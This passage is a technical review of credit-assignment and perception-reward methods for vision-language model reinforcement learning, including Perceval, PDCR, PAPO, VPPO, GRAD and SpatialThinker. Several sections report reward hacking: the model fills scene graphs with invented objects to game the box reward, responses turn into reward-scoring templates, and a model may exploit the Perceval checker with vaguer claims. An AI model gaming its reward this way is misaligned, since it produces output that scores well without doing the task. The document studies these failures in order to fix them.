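A judge or a second reader can detect a bad description, but a single score doesn't show which sentence is wrong. If a response makes nine true claims about an image and one false one, GRPO raises or lowers the probability of all ten together. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response earned the reward. Several methods try to solve it for single claims, steps or tokens, and most add one to three points of average accuracy over ordinary training. They are less good at crediting an accurate reading of the image when the reasoning after it fails.

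### Marking false claims

Perceval is a VLM trained to find perception errors in other models' responses. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* describes two versions, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, both based on Qwen2.5-VL. Given the image, the question and a response, Perceval lists the response's claims about the image and checks them one by one. It then either declares the response correct or copies the wrong passages word for word. A program finds those passages in the response and marks their tokens.

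The supplement to *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* gives an example in which a response mentions a surfboard behind a man on a bicycle. Perceval classifies the object as probably a tyre and flags the whole sentence about the surfboard as an error, including its harmless words. It also flags the claim that the man is riding the bicycle, because he appears to be stationary. This second judgment is debatable, but training would penalize both sentences equally.

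For token $t$ in a response with advantage $A$, the new advantage is

$$A'_t = A - \alpha\, m_t\, |A|,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Perceval's developers used $\alpha = 0.1$. The next table applies this to the four rollouts on the triangle problem, assuming that Perceval finds both misreadings.

| Rollout | Reading of the angles | Answer | Advantage of the misread or correctly read angle, GRPO | With Perceval |
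|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Right | +1 | +1 |
| B | Misread | Right | +1 | +0.9 |
| C | Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |
| D | Misread | Wrong | −1 | −1.1 |

The update still encourages B's misreading, only a tenth less than before, and still discourages C's accurate reading. Since $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, a marked token in a successful response never gets a negative advantage. If all rollouts for a question earn the same reward, $A$ is zero and the marks have no effect.

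### How good is the checker?

Most of Perceval's training questions come from visual search, where a model must find a small object in a large image. Qwen2.5-VL answered each question three times, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the responses in the format described above. Perceval then learned to imitate these checks through supervised fine-tuning.

The paper doesn't report how often Perceval's verdicts are right, which is the most important missing number. Two other results are indirect evidence. In the first, Perceval's developers used it after training to correct a 3-billion-parameter model's responses. They cut each response just before the first marked passage, let the model continue from there, and repeated this until Perceval found no more errors or a limit was reached. On V\*, a visual search test, accuracy was 88.0% with up to four rounds and 89.5% with up to 16, compared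 with 85.9% when taking the most common answer among 16 separate responses. Perceval's marks therefore seem to contain useful information, though cutting responses at random places would have been a better comparison.

The second result is that the share of responses in which Perceval found errors fell at first during reinforcement learning and then levelled off. The developers argue that a model exploiting Perceval would have pushed the share down further, but the plateau doesn't rule out exploitation. The model may have learned early to make vaguer claims, and some of the errors Perceval still found may be false alarms. Having people check a sample of responses from the beginning and end of training would help settle this.

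In reinforcement learning, the developers applied Perceval only to questions that depend on perception and used plain GRPO for the rest, including mathematics.

| Test set | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* (visual search) | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK (basic perception) | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| MATH-Vision | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
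| ChartQA | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Average of all eight sets | 58.2 | 59.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 |

V\* has only 191 questions, so the gains on it amount to six more correct answers for the smaller model and four for the larger one. The gains on MATH-Vision are more interesting because training on mathematics problems did not use Perceval.

Scores varied a lot with the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 78.5% on V\*, below plain GRPO. The developers attribute this to the penalty also falling on harmless words in marked sentences. But even this penalty only lowers an advantage of 1 to 0.7, so some of the variation between settings may be chance. The developers also chose $\alpha$ using some of the test sets on which they report their main results, which probably inflates those results a little.

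### Scoring each step by the model's confidence

A checker like Perceval has to be trained and then run on every response. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, instead get a score for each step from the model being trained. They split a response into steps and, after each one, measure the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The step's gain is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

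$$g_k = \log p(\text{correct answer after step } k) - \log p(\text{correct answer after step } k-1).$$

Suppose the model gives the correct answer, 70°, a probability of 10% at the start and 40% after reading both angles correctly. The reading then has a gain of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Misreading an angle would usually make 70° less likely, so its gain would be negative. The gain can therefore distinguish rollout B's misreading from A's accurate reading, even though both reach the right answer.

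However, the method scores a step by its return, which is the step's own gain plus the discounted gains of later steps. If rollout C's subtraction error cuts the probability of the correct answer from 40% to 5%, the error has a gain of −2.08. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the accurate reading before it has a return of 1.39 − 1.87, or about −0.5, so the reading is again partly blamed for the reasoning error. And because the score measures only whether a step makes the correct answer more likely, a false claim that happens to do so can earn credit.

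Yoon and colleagues took this reward from an earlier method for text, PACR, which rescales the returns of all steps in a group together. The lowest return becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\text{scaled return} = \frac{G - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}}.$$

Their own method, PDCR, rescales visual and textual steps separately. The table shows why this can matter, using six made-up returns.

| Step | Return | Scaled together | Scaled separately |
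|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, poor | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Visual, good | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Textual | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Textual | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Textual | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Textual | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |

When all six are scaled together, the highest and lowest returns both come from textual steps, and the good visual step scores only 0.1 more than the poor one. Scaling the visual steps separately raises this difference to 1. The difference would also be 1 if their returns were 0.00 and 0.01, so separate scaling can magnify noise.

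PDCR sorts the steps by measuring how much less probable each becomes when a blank white image replaces the real one. An algorithm then finds the threshold that best divides the steps into two groups. The resulting grouping matched a GPT model's labels for 76.2% of steps, only a modest improvement on the 68.6% that would have matched if every step had been called textual.

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models on the 47,000 questions used for Vision-SR1 and averaged accuracy over seven test sets.

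| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6 | 51.5 |
| Confidence reward, all steps scaled together (PACR) | 44.4 | 52.2 |
| Confidence reward, steps split at random | 44.1 | 52.3 |
| Confidence reward, visual and textual steps split (PDCR) | 45.2 | 52.9 |

About half of the gain over GRPO comes from the confidence reward and half from separating the two kinds of step. The random-split control shows that scaling two groups of steps separately doesn't help when the steps are grouped at random. But PDCR leads the random split by only 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger one, so confirming that lead would take repeated runs.

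### PAPO: making the response depend on the image

Other methods keep the ordinary answer reward and change how the model learns from it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to perception. Their method, PAPO, compares the probability of each response given the real image with its probability when random patches covering about 60% of the image are blacked out. It adds a term to the objective that rewards a large difference:

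$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(o \mid q, I)\,\|\,\pi(o \mid q, I_{\text{mask}})\big].$$

Here $o$ is the response, $q$ the question, $I$ the image and $I_{\text{mask}}$ the masked version. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. PAPO estimates it as $r - \log r - 1$, where $r$ is the probability of the output given the full image divided by its probability given the masked one. If the model writes "50" with a probability of 0.6 given the full image and 0.2 given the masked one, $r$ is 3 and the estimate is about 0.9. If a word is equally probable with either image, the estimate is 0.

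The model can also raise this term without reading the image any better. If the probability given the masked image fell from 0.2 to 0.06, the estimate would rise from 0.9 to about 6.7, even though the model would be no more likely to write "50" given the full image. The divergence has no upper limit, so the model can always raise the term further this way.

Wang and colleagues found that training could collapse as a result. With $\gamma = 0.04$, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for plain GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at $\gamma = 0.02$, a value that was safe for the smaller model, and began inserting unrelated words into its reasoning. Blacking out the entire image made training collapse sooner. Shortly before the collapse, the model became less certain of its word choices with both the real and the masked image, so Wang and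 colleagues added a penalty on uncertainty in both cases. This prevented the collapse at $\gamma = 0.02$ but not at $\gamma = 0.04$.

PAPO's benefit depends heavily on what one compares it with. The table gives averages over nine scores.

| Baseline | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| GRPO, 7B | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| GRPO without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, 3B | 50.2 | 53.2 |
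| GRPO without that penalty, 7B | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| DAPO, 3B | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| DAPO, 7B | 55.0 | 63.2 |

The largest gain, in the last row, is measured against a baseline that collapsed during training. For the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, about three fifths of the gain came from a single counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. GRPO without the drift penalty had almost the same average as PAPO. The gains for the smaller model are more convincing. Wang and colleagues also found 30.5% fewer perception errors after training with PAPO, which suggests at least some of the improvement is in perception.

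### VPPO: updating only the tokens that depend on the image

*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also compares the model's predictions with and without the image, but uses the difference to choose which tokens to include in the update. At each position in a response, its method, VPPO, measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change when the image is made uninformative. Most tokens hardly depend on the image, so VPPO updates the model using only the 40% of tokens in each response that depend on it most. It also multiplies the response's advantage by a factor that starts at 0.9 and rises with the response's average dependence on the image.

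Unlike PAPO, VPPO doesn't directly reward the model for increasing the difference, so training is less likely to exaggerate it. But the answer still determines whether each update makes the selected tokens more or less likely. In rollout C, "50°" and "60°" would probably be among those tokens, and the update would make both less likely because of the later subtraction error. If C depended more on the image than the other rollouts, the second adjustment would increase the penalty. The selected tokens can also include non-perceptual words, such as "since" and "therefore" in one of Huang and colleagues' examples.

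Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K and averaged accuracy over eight test sets.

| Tokens used in the update | Average |
|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | 55.0 |
| A random 40% | 54.8 |
| The 40% about which the model is least certain | 55.7 |
| The 40% that depend most on the image | 57.1 |
| The same 40%, with weighting of whole responses (VPPO) | 57.5 |

The choice of tokens matters more than their number. Huang and colleagues argue that using fewer tokens makes the updates less noisy, but by their formula, choosing a random 40% of tokens would reduce the noise about as much, and doing so didn't help. At 32 billion parameters, VPPO's lead over DAPO shrank to 1.1 points (64.6 against 63.5).

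Huang and colleagues added a small penalty on uncertainty to DAPO, without PAPO's masking term, and it scored 55.0. PAPO scored 55.3 on the same test sets, so much of its large lead over DAPO in the original experiments probably came from preventing collapse.

It is unclear why VPPO works when Wu and colleagues' attempt to give transcriptions more weight failed on the graph puzzles. One difference is that VPPO removes the other tokens instead of multiplying the advantages of the perceptual ones, so no single token has a much larger effect on the update. The share of tokens kept may also matter, since Lu and colleagues got poor results when they kept only the most perceptual 20%.

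*ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to questions about several images, which models often try to answer from just one. The method compares each token's probability given all the images with its probability given the single image that predicts it best. Tokens that need more than one image get more credit. Accuracy on the paper's benchmark rose by 2.6 to 6.0 points in three models, more than twice the gain from any of five other training objectives, including three designed for images.

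### Measuring what better perception could fix

If these methods improve perception, they should help most where perception causes the most errors. The comparison of fixable errors that Yang and colleagues made on 17 test sets, which they call PARA, offers a way to test this. For one model and one benchmark, let $F$ be the questions the model gets wrong, $P$ those that a stronger model's description of the image fixes, and $R$ those that the stronger model gets right from the weaker model's description. Then

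$$\text{perceptual headroom} = \frac{|P|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{reasoning headroom} = \frac{|R|}{|F|}.$$

An error can belong to both sets. If a model makes 100 errors, of which better descriptions fix 50 and better reasoning fixes 40, and 25 errors are in both sets, the headrooms are 0.5 and 0.4. Yang and colleagues also calculate the share of all fixable errors that better reasoning can fix. In this example, it is 40 of the 65 fixable errors, or 0.62.

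| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-4B, perceptual / reasoning | Gemma-3-27B, perceptual / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench | 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.54 |
| MME (general abilities) | 0.38 / 0.47 | 0.79 / 0.51 |
| MathVista | 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.09 |

A benchmark's name isn't a reliable guide to what limits a model. On MME, better reasoning would fix more of Qwen's errors, while better perception would fix more of Gemma's. On MathVista, better perception would help both models more, but neither improvement would fix most of their errors.

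The method assumes that a written description captures most of what a model sees. Yang and colleagues tested this by having each model answer questions from a description it had written without seeing the questions. Average accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when the models answered from the image.

The two headrooms aren't quite comparable, however. An error counts towards perceptual headroom if the model answers correctly when given a description from either of two stronger models, with or without the image, so it has up to four chances. Reasoning headroom allows only two chances and excludes questions that the stronger model can't answer from the original image. Some multiple-choice errors will also disappear by luck when the prompt changes, and repeating the test with an uninformative description would show how many.

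### What the trend across benchmarks can show

As mentioned earlier, reinforcement learning brought smaller gains where models had started with more perceptual headroom. Yang and colleagues found this trend with different algorithms and model sizes, and they conclude that current training makes better use of reasoning headroom than of perceptual headroom.

This agrees with the controlled experiments on puzzles, but it is weaker evidence. Across the seven benchmarks for which Yang and colleagues publish GRPO scores, the correlation between relative improvement and perceptual headroom is about −0.65 for Qwen3-VL-2B and −0.48 for Qwen3-VL-4B. Without MATH-Vision, both correlations are close to zero. The 2-billion-parameter model's score on that test rose from 13.5 to 18.1, a gain of 4.6 points but a relative improvement of 34%. Measuring relative improvement gives low-scoring benchmarks like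 this one a lot of influence.

The headrooms are also rough estimates, because Yang and colleagues used only 200 questions per benchmark. Qwen3-VL-4B gets about 92% of ScienceQA right, so its headroom there is estimated from fewer than 20 errors.

A trend across benchmarks can show where training tends to leave fixable errors, but not that poor perception caused the smaller gains, because benchmarks also differ in their answer formats, their similarity to the training questions and how much room the starting score leaves for improvement. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the trend also doesn't predict the result for any particular task. To test whether perception is the cause, researchers have to change the perception signal and see which scores change.

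### Why a stronger signal didn't help most where perception was weakest

Yang and colleagues tried this with two methods, Vision-SR1 and VPPO. As described earlier, raising the weight of Vision-SR1's self-reward didn't reliably help more where perception was weakest. Reducing the share of tokens that VPPO updates didn't consistently help there either.

They explain this by how the training signal reaches the model's attention to the image. Let $a$ be the attention weights on the image, $h$ the visual information that those weights pass on, and $z$ the scores from which the model chooses its next token. The gradient of the loss with respect to attention is

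$$\nabla_a \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z \mathcal{L}.$$

Both methods change only the last factor, by changing the tokens' advantages. They affect attention only through the model's output. A loss on attention itself would add a term that acts on attention directly.

The equation is correct, but it doesn't show that the indirect signal is too weak, since training adjusts almost everything inside a neural network indirectly. A simpler explanation is that giving a signal more weight also strengthens its mistakes. Vision-SR1's reward ignores false details that don't affect the answer, and VPPO's updates still penalize accurate readings in responses with wrong answers.

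Yang and colleagues also tested OPAD, an existing method that trains attention directly by preserving the attention patterns of successful responses and pushing the model away from those of unsuccessful ones. As they increased OPAD's weight, the downward trend became roughly flat, so benchmarks with a lot of perceptual headroom were no longer at a disadvantage. This doesn't mean that perception improved, because a trend can also flatten when the gains on other benchmarks shrink. In their main comparison, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 20.3 on PerceptionBench with OPAD, compared with 21.3 with GRPO and 22.7 before training.

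### GRAD: copying attention from the best response

OPAD has the same problem as the answer reward, because it can push the model away from looking at the right place when a later calculation fails. GRAD, Yang and colleagues' own method, only ever pulls attention towards a pattern:

1. The model writes eight responses to a question, and the checker scores the answers.
2. GRAD selects the response with the highest reward, or the shortest one if several tie.
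3. For each response, it averages the attention on every part of the image over all the response's tokens, using only the model's last layer.
4. It trains responses with below-average rewards to match the selected response's attention.

The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRAD}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \max(-A_i, 0)\; D_{\text{JS}}\big(p_i \,\|\, p_{\text{best}}\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of responses with negative advantages, $p_i$ is a response's average attention over the image, and $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two such patterns differ. The worse the response did, the harder GRAD pulls.

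In the triangle example, rollouts A and B tie, so GRAD would select the shorter one. If that is B, GRAD trains the attention in rollouts C and D to match that of a response that misread the figure. The method relies on the selected response usually attending to the right part of the image. Averaging attention over the whole response also discards its order, so GRAD can't link each step to the part of the image it used.

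Even so, it had the highest average across seven benchmarks in Yang and colleagues' comparison, where they trained every method on the Vision-SR1 questions.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B, average | Qwen3-VL-4B, average | Qwen3-VL-4B, PerceptionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 54.6 | 24.8 |
| GRPO | 46.5 | 57.0 | 25.7 |
| OPAD | 46.1 | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| VPPO | 47.3 | 57.5 | 25.9 |
| Vision-SR1 | 47.9 | 58.2 | 29.1 |
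| GRAD | 49.4 | 59.5 | 27.9 |

Vision-SR1 did better than GRAD on PerceptionBench, the most direct test of perception. Leaving aside MME, which uses a different scale, GRAD's largest gain over GRPO on the 4-billion-parameter model was on MATH-Vision (40.5 against 37.1). Adding GRAD to Vision-SR1 raised the 2-billion-parameter model's average by another 2.1 points, to about 50.0. Adding it to VPPO raised the average by only 0.7 points, which left the combination below GRAD alone.

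The choice of response to copy seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues chose it at random and also dropped the restriction to image tokens, the average fell to 45.5, below GRPO. Dropping only the restriction gave 47.9. Supervising too much of the attention can also lower performance. Training it in the top 16 layers instead of only the last one lowered the average to 44.3.

Yang and colleagues also found that the larger model's perceptual headroom fell on five of the seven benchmarks with GRAD and on two with GRPO, as one would expect if GRAD improved perception. But all of these results come from a single random seed, and a change in headroom is hard to interpret because training also changes which errors remain. For example, if training fixes mostly reasoning errors, perceptual headroom can rise even though the model reads images as well as before.

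## SpatialThinker: scoring a scene graph

SpatialThinker, a family of models released in November 2025, describes an image with a scene graph, which lists the objects in the image, their positions and the relations between them. A program can compare this graph directly with annotations, whereas Perceval must first work out which sentences in a response are claims about the image. With rewards for its scene graphs, a 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 7.7 points over 14 test sets, compared with 4.4 points with rewards for answers and format alone. An early version of the reward also led to one of the clearest measured cases of reward hacking in this field. The developers countered it with a score for the number of objects and relations listed. Later they also began to reward accurate boxes only when the answer is correct, a rule that has its own drawbacks.

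### A graph for one question

Suppose a photograph shows a man sitting on a bench and a dog lying in front of it. The question asks where the dog is relative to the bench the man is sitting on. A scene graph for this question has three objects and two relations.

| Object | Box in pixels (left, top, right, bottom) | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 210, 90, 330, 360 | Sitting on the bench |
| Bench | 150, 220, 480, 380 | – |
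| Dog | 300, 330, 450, 450 | In front of the bench |

SpatialThinker's responses have four parts: a description of the image, the scene graph, the reasoning and the answer.

The true graphs come from Visual Genome, a public collection of images in which people marked objects and relations. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 56,224 multiple-choice questions from these annotations, and the developers kept the 10,000 it rated highest. They used GPT-4o to remove questions with doubtful answers, which left 6,895 for training and 692 for validation. Half of the questions are about relations such as "behind" or "near", and the others cover depth, distance, size, counting and similar topics.

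For each question, a program trims the true graph to the objects and relations the question mentions. Models trained on complete graphs learned to describe whole scenes, including irrelevant background objects.

### The four parts of the reward

The total reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[R_f = 1]\,\big(0.1\,R_f + 0.2\,R_c + 0.5\,R_a + 0.2\cdot\mathbf{1}[R_a = 1]\,R_s\big).$$

- $R_f$ is the format reward. It is 1 if all four parts are present, in order and readable by the program. Otherwise the whole response earns nothing.
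- $R_c$ compares the numbers of objects and relations with those in the true graph. The object count makes up 70% of this score and the relation count 30%, and each falls in proportion to the relative error.
- $R_a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.
- $R_s$ measures how well the boxes fit. It counts only if the answer is correct.

To calculate $R_s$, the program matches predicted objects to true ones with the Hungarian algorithm, as Yu and colleagues did for object detection, and then scores the matched boxes by complete IoU (CIoU). CIoU starts from ordinary IoU and subtracts penalties for the distance between the boxes' centres and for a difference in proportions. Ordinary IoU is zero for every box that misses its object, but CIoU also reflects how far away the box is, so training can favour the nearer of two misses. In its standard form, CIoU gives about −0.25 to a box that misses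 a 10-pixel square by 2 pixels, and −0.68 to one of the same size that misses it by 40.

Suppose the model finds the man, the bench and the dog but also lists a tree, gives two relations, and has an average box score of 0.6. The object count scores 2/3 because the model lists four objects instead of three, and the relation count scores 1. $R_c$ is therefore 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.77.

| Part | Weight | Contribution, right answer | Contribution, wrong answer |
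|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Counts | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Answer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Boxes | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.87 | 0.25 |

This reward doesn't check whether the relations are true. If the graph wrongly put the dog behind the bench, the count and box scores would stay the same. The boxes are two-dimensional, so they show where the dog appears in the picture but not how far it is from the camera. Other methods score 3D boxes and centres. Only the answer reward can penalize the wrong relation, and only if the model relies on that relation to answer.

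The count score also requires less perception than it seems to. The true graph contains only objects that the question names, so a model can often get the number right by counting the nouns in the question.

### Extra boxes and fewer right answers

The developers arrived at this reward after simpler versions failed. They report accuracy on the validation questions as they added each part.

| Reward and data | Accuracy |
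|---|---|
| Answer and format | 74.9% |
| Adding the box score | 23.7% |
| Adding the count score | 61.7% |
| Adding the gate and trimming the graphs | 76.3% |
| Filtering the questions with GPT-4o | 87.9% |

The first box score cut accuracy to about the level of guessing among four options. The matching step picks the best-fitting boxes and does not penalize extra ones. If a random box had a 10% chance of fitting an object well, at least one of 20 random boxes would fit it 88% of the time. So the model learned to fill its graphs with invented objects in different places. The box reward in *Visual-RFT++* had the opposite weakness of ignoring missed objects. SpatialThinker's count score penalizes both too many objects and too few.

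Even with the count score, accuracy was 13 points lower than without any reward for the graph. The developers give two reasons. Scoring every object in the scene encouraged exhaustive descriptions, and improving the boxes made the model's answers worse. They trimmed the graphs to fix the first problem and added the gate to fix the second. The table combines both changes in one row, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

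The repaired reward beat the answer-and-format reward by only 1.4 points, or about ten of the 692 questions, which could be chance. The much larger gain in the last row came from better questions, though some of it may reflect an easier test, because the filter also removed doubtful questions from the validation set.

Changing how the count score was split between objects and relations had little effect on accuracy. Four splits gave accuracies from 74.9% to 76.0%, a difference of eight questions. The developers also found that when rewards were designed to supervise every detail, responses could turn into templates that scored well on each part of the reward while accuracy fell.

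### Results beyond the training questions

The evidence for the full method comes mainly from other test sets. SpatialThinker trains Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for 75 steps, using eight rollouts per question and no prior fine-tuning. The table shows average gains over the models before this training. Six of the 14 test sets contain real-world and general image questions, which differ more from the training data than the spatial questions do.

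| Training on the same questions | 3B, all 14 sets | 7B, all 14 sets | 3B, six real-world sets | 7B, six real-world sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +3.9 | +2.1 | +4.6 | +2.8 |
| Answer and format rewards | +5.2 | +4.4 | +4.9 | +1.9 |
| SpatialThinker | +9.1 | +7.7 | +7.6 | +5.3 |

On the real-world sets, the larger model's biggest gains over the version trained with answer and format rewards were on V\*, a visual search test (81.7% against 73.9%), and HallusionBench (66.4% against 60.7%). Both tests require careful looking, so a perception reward could plausibly have produced these gains.

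However, the comparison doesn't isolate that reward. The baseline model reasoned and answered without writing a scene graph, and format made up half of its reward, compared with a tenth of SpatialThinker's. SpatialThinker's lead could come from the scene graph scores, from listing objects and positions first, or from the different reward weights. Training a model to write scene graphs while rewarding only its answers and format would help separate these explanations.

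The developers also suggest that 2D boxes, combined with relations that involve depth, teach the model about three dimensions. The results on CV-Bench, which tests four spatial skills, support this only for the smaller model.

| CV-Bench task | 3B, answer and format | 3B, SpatialThinker | 7B, answer and format | 7B, SpatialThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 67.5 | 68.5 | 58.9 | 68.7 |
| Relations in the picture | 73.7 | 73.5 | 78.8 | 86.7 |
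| Depth | 64.0 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Distance | 69.2 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 76.2 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage was mostly in counting and relations between objects in a picture, the skills closest to what the reward measures. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it was mostly in depth. On a second depth test, from BLINK, the larger model did slightly worse with SpatialThinker (72.6%) than with answer and format rewards (75.0%).

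The same reward raised the average of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model from 68.1% to 74.5%, but the developers had no answer-only version of that model for comparison. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.5%, above GPT-4o's 65.8% and just below GPT-5's 71.5%. Newer commercial models have since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Right answers from wrong graphs

To see how much the graph matters, the developers compared the 7-billion-parameter model's graphs with the true ones on the 692 validation questions. They measured overlap as the number of items in both graphs divided by the number in either. Overlap averaged 0.96 for object types but only 0.32 for relations. This is roughly what one would expect from a reward that never checks relations, although differences in wording, such as "beside" for "next to", probably also lower the relation score.

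| Overlap of relations | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 221 | 11 | 95.3% |
| Below 0.5 | 365 | 95 | 79.3% |

More than three fifths of the right answers followed a graph with low overlap. The correlation between an accurate graph and a right answer was 0.21, lower than the 0.34 to 0.43 between accurate transcriptions and rewards on the graph and Sudoku puzzles. (Overall accuracy in this analysis is 84.7%, whereas the developers' main results give 92.8% for the same model and questions. They don't explain the difference.)

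The developers conclude that a correct graph reliably improves the answer, by about 16 points. But a simple photograph makes both the graph and the question easier, so the same pattern would appear even if the model ignored its graph. A better test would be to give the model the true graph and count how many answers change, as Wu and colleagues did with the true transcriptions of their puzzles.

Other projects reward the relations themselves. *Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the graph as the final output, and its main reward is the share of true relations that the model reproduces with the right subject, relation and object. This reward would penalize putting the dog behind the bench. But it measures only recall, so a model can raise its score by listing more relations, much as SpatialThinker's first version did with boxes. *SceneGraphVLM* (2026), which builds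 scene graphs from video, therefore adds penalties for objects and relations that the annotations don't support.

*Scene Graph Thinking* (2026) scores the objects a model visits while it reasons over a graph. One reward checks whether the model grounds each object correctly, and another checks whether the object is relevant to the question. The method doesn't prescribe the order of the relations, so the model can reach the answer by different routes.

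### Paying for boxes only when the answer is right

SpatialThinker's gate is meant to prioritize correct answers. Without it, a model could earn reward for precise boxes that didn't help it answer. Noisy scores are another reason for a gate. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) describes Argos, which combines scores for answers, grounding and reasoning. The grounding and reasoning scores count only if the answer score reaches a threshold, so that noise in them can't pull the model away from correct answers.

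How much a gate matters depends on the weights. In SpatialThinker, a well-formatted response with a right answer earns at least 0.6, provided the other scores don't fall below zero. Without the gate, a wrong answer with perfect counts and boxes would earn 0.5, so the right answer would still win. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, give much more weight to intermediate steps:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{ans}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{ans}}\,R_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}}).$$

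Here $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of the model's steps whose results match a reference solution, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the stated answer. A right answer with no matching steps gets 0.35. Without the gate on the step score, a wrong answer with four fifths of its steps matching would get about 0.70, so this reward needs the gate. The trained models improved by 3.6 to 4.4 points over the untrained versions, but the researchers didn't test the reward without the gate.

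A gate also doesn't prevent a model's average reward from rising while its accuracy falls. Suppose a model gets 75% of answers right with an average box score of 0.4. Leaving out format and counts, SpatialThinker's reward averages about 0.44. If accuracy falls to 70% and the box score rises to 0.9, the average rises to 0.48. The gate only reduces the gain in reward from such a trade.

The drawback of the gate is that accurate boxes earn no reward when the reasoning after them fails. The table shows this for four rollouts with perfect format and counts.

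| Rollout | Box score | Answer | Advantage with gate | Advantage without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Right | +1.19 | +1.21 |
| B | 0.2 | Right | +0.79 | +0.74 |
| C | 0.8 | Wrong | −0.99 | −0.74 |
| D | 0.2 | Wrong | −0.99 | −1.21 |

With the gate, C's accurate boxes and D's poor ones get the same penalty. Removing the gate helps C only a little, because the answer has more weight than the boxes.

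The gate makes a bigger difference when all four answers are wrong. Without it, GRPO would scale up the differences in box scores, giving the two rollouts with accurate boxes an advantage of +1 and the two with inaccurate boxes −1. With the gate, the boxes have no effect, and GRPO instead scales up any differences in the number of objects listed. On the hardest questions, the model can therefore learn about object counts but not positions.

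This probably did SpatialThinker little harm, because its questions were fairly easy. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model already answered 77.5% of the validation questions correctly, and after training only 11 of the 232 graphs with accurate relations led to a wrong answer. The harm could be much greater on harder tasks. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen solved only 10.2% of the graph-colouring puzzles used by Wu and colleagues, so a gate would have withheld the perception reward from about nine responses in ten. Their ungated reward improved results in three of four settings, but they didn't try a gated one.

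The closest experiment to a direct comparison is Just and colleagues' test of description rewards. The hard gate did slightly better there, but this is weak support for gating, and the experiment used a different kind of perception reward from SpatialThinker's.

With a gate, a correct answer also serves as a sign that the work before it deserves credit, and this sign can become less reliable during training. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on spatial questions from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 steps, while the share of responses with inconsistent reasoning rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. The paper's own method, which constrains the quality of the reasoning during training, reached 67.2% accuracy with 1.7% inconsistent responses, so at least in this case, better reasoning did not lower accuracy.

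Some methods protect answer accuracy without withholding credit for perception. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) normalizes the grounding score across the whole batch of training responses, separately from the answer and format scores, and then adds the two results with a chosen weight. Accurate grounding therefore raises a response's reward even if the answer is wrong.

PEARL, the checklist method from Zhang and colleagues, reverses the gate by using perception to determine whether the model trains on the solution. It also keeps questions that every solution gets wrong, as long as the checklist scores vary, so the model can learn to read images it can't yet reason about.

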